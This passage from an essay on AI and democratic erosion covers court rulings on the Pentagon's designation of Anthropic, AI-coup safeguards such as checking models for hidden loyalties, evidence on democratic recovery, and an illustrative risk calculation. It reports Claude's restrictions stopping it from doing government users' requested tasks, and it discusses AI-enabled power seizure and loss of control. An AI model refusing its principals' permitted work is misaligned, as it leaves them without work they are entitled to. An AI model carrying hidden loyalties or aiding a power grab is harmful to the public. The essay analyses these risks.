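The courts have disagreed about what the department did next. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, called its measures "illegal and baseless", as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports. She found no meaningful threat to national security and described the designation as "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. The department could stop buying Claude, but it could not order other agencies to drop the company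 or forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with it, as Popular AI explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

In September an appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on a parallel designation under a 2018 procurement law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the majority's reasons were that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation that was under way. The majority held that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to weigh such risks.

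In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that it gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

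The majority had a point, because an army cannot easily rely on software that may refuse a task during an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States fights. Davidson and colleagues count company leaders among the most likely plotters, so a company's veto is not a safe substitute for public control. Amodei prefers legislation, which would answer this objection because Congress could set the same limits with a democratic mandate, but Congress is the check that has weakened most.

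The dispute also tests a safeguard in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson and colleagues hoped that technically enforced terms of service would restrain a leader because he could not remove them by himself. Hegseth could not remove Anthropic's terms, but he could drop the company as a supplier. A limit in one company's contract protects the public only if its competitors insist on the same limit or the government cannot do without that company.

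Their other safeguards depend less on a single firm. They propose that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and ensure that no one person can command enough military AI to stage a coup. They admit that a powerful leader could scrap many of these rules on his way to seizing power. But they think some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity, and that early rules could prevent such opportunities.

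### Whether a flawed democracy can correct itself

The best counterargument is that democracies often recover. Nord and colleagues report that about 70 percent of episodes of decline in the current worldwide wave have ended in reversal, usually around the end of the first electoral cycle. In Brazil, voters removed Jair Bolsonaro in 2022, and a court later convicted him of attempting a coup. Polish voters removed a government that had spent eight years weakening the courts and the press. South Korea was on V-Dem's list of declining countries one year and close to joining its list of improving ones the next.

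America's score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered only to 0.79 by 2023. Poland's score is also still below its 2015 level, and Zambia recovered in 2022 but was an autocracy again by 2025. Still, the comparison with a one-party state favours democracy, because Polish voters could change course after eight years, while Chinese reformers had to wait until Mao died after 27 years in power.

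But these recoveries took place without advanced AI. Nord and colleagues attribute them to honest elections, independent courts and parliaments, free media, and large peaceful protests, and they stress acting early. A government with a loyal automated workforce would have less to fear from protests and strikes, and could ignore a court order without persuading any official to go along. Past reversals are therefore good evidence that an eroding democracy can recover before a few people control such a workforce, but much weaker evidence about what would happen afterwards.

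Faster AI progress would make this problem worse. The dispute over Claude began in earnest in February, and in late November Anthropic was still waiting to learn whether the full appeals court would hear it. If AI progress were ten times as fast as usual, those nine months would bring more than seven years' worth of technological change. Even if a court reached the right decision about a system, the army could have replaced that system several times by then.

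### A sum with invented numbers

How much these doubts matter depends on how they compare with the danger from a rising autocracy. Suppose the autocracy has a 0.2 chance of gaining a decisive lead in AI and, if it does, a 0.5 chance of abusing that lead to concentrate power permanently. The leading democracy has a 0.6 chance of gaining the lead and, if it does, a 0.1 chance of abusing it in the same way. There is a 0.2 chance that nobody gains a decisive lead. The total risk is the chance that either state gains the lead and abuses it.

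| Change | Risk from the autocracy | Risk from the democracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Half of the autocracy's chance of a lead passes to the democracy | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.12 |
| The autocracy becomes as safe as the democracy | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.08 |
| The democracy's chance of abuse doubles | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.22 |

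With these numbers, political reform in the autocracy helps twice as much as slowing its technological catch-up, though other countries have far more control over chip exports than over its politics. Erosion in the democracy does more harm than slowing the autocracy does good. The democracy's mistakes do a lot of harm because it is the state most likely to lead, even though it is only one-fifth as likely as the autocracy to abuse a lead.

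The two policies can also interfere with each other. Suppose the democracy halves its rival's chances by putting all its AI companies into one secret project, but this raises the chance of abuse at home to *q*. The total risk is then 0.05 + 0.7*q*, which exceeds the original 0.16 once *q* is above about 0.157. The benefit would therefore disappear if the chance of abuse at home rose by about six percentage points.

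Nobody knows the real numbers, and the sum simplifies a great deal. It treats each state's chance of abuse as fixed, though a decisive lead might last through many governments. If each four-year term carried a 2 percent risk, the total risk would be about 10 percent after twenty years and 40 percent after a century, close to the figure for the autocracy. The sum also counts every abuse as equally bad and leaves out the chance that a company gains the lead or that people lose control of the AI. It also leaves open whether a democracy that permanently respected its own citizens' rights but dictated to everyone else would count as abusing its lead.

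It also leaves out war. The harder the democracy presses its advantage, the more reason its rival has to attack first. Slowing the autocracy lowers the risk in the table by 0.04. If doing so also raised the chance of a great-power war by more than 0.04, and such a war were as bad as a permanent dictatorship, the world would be less safe.
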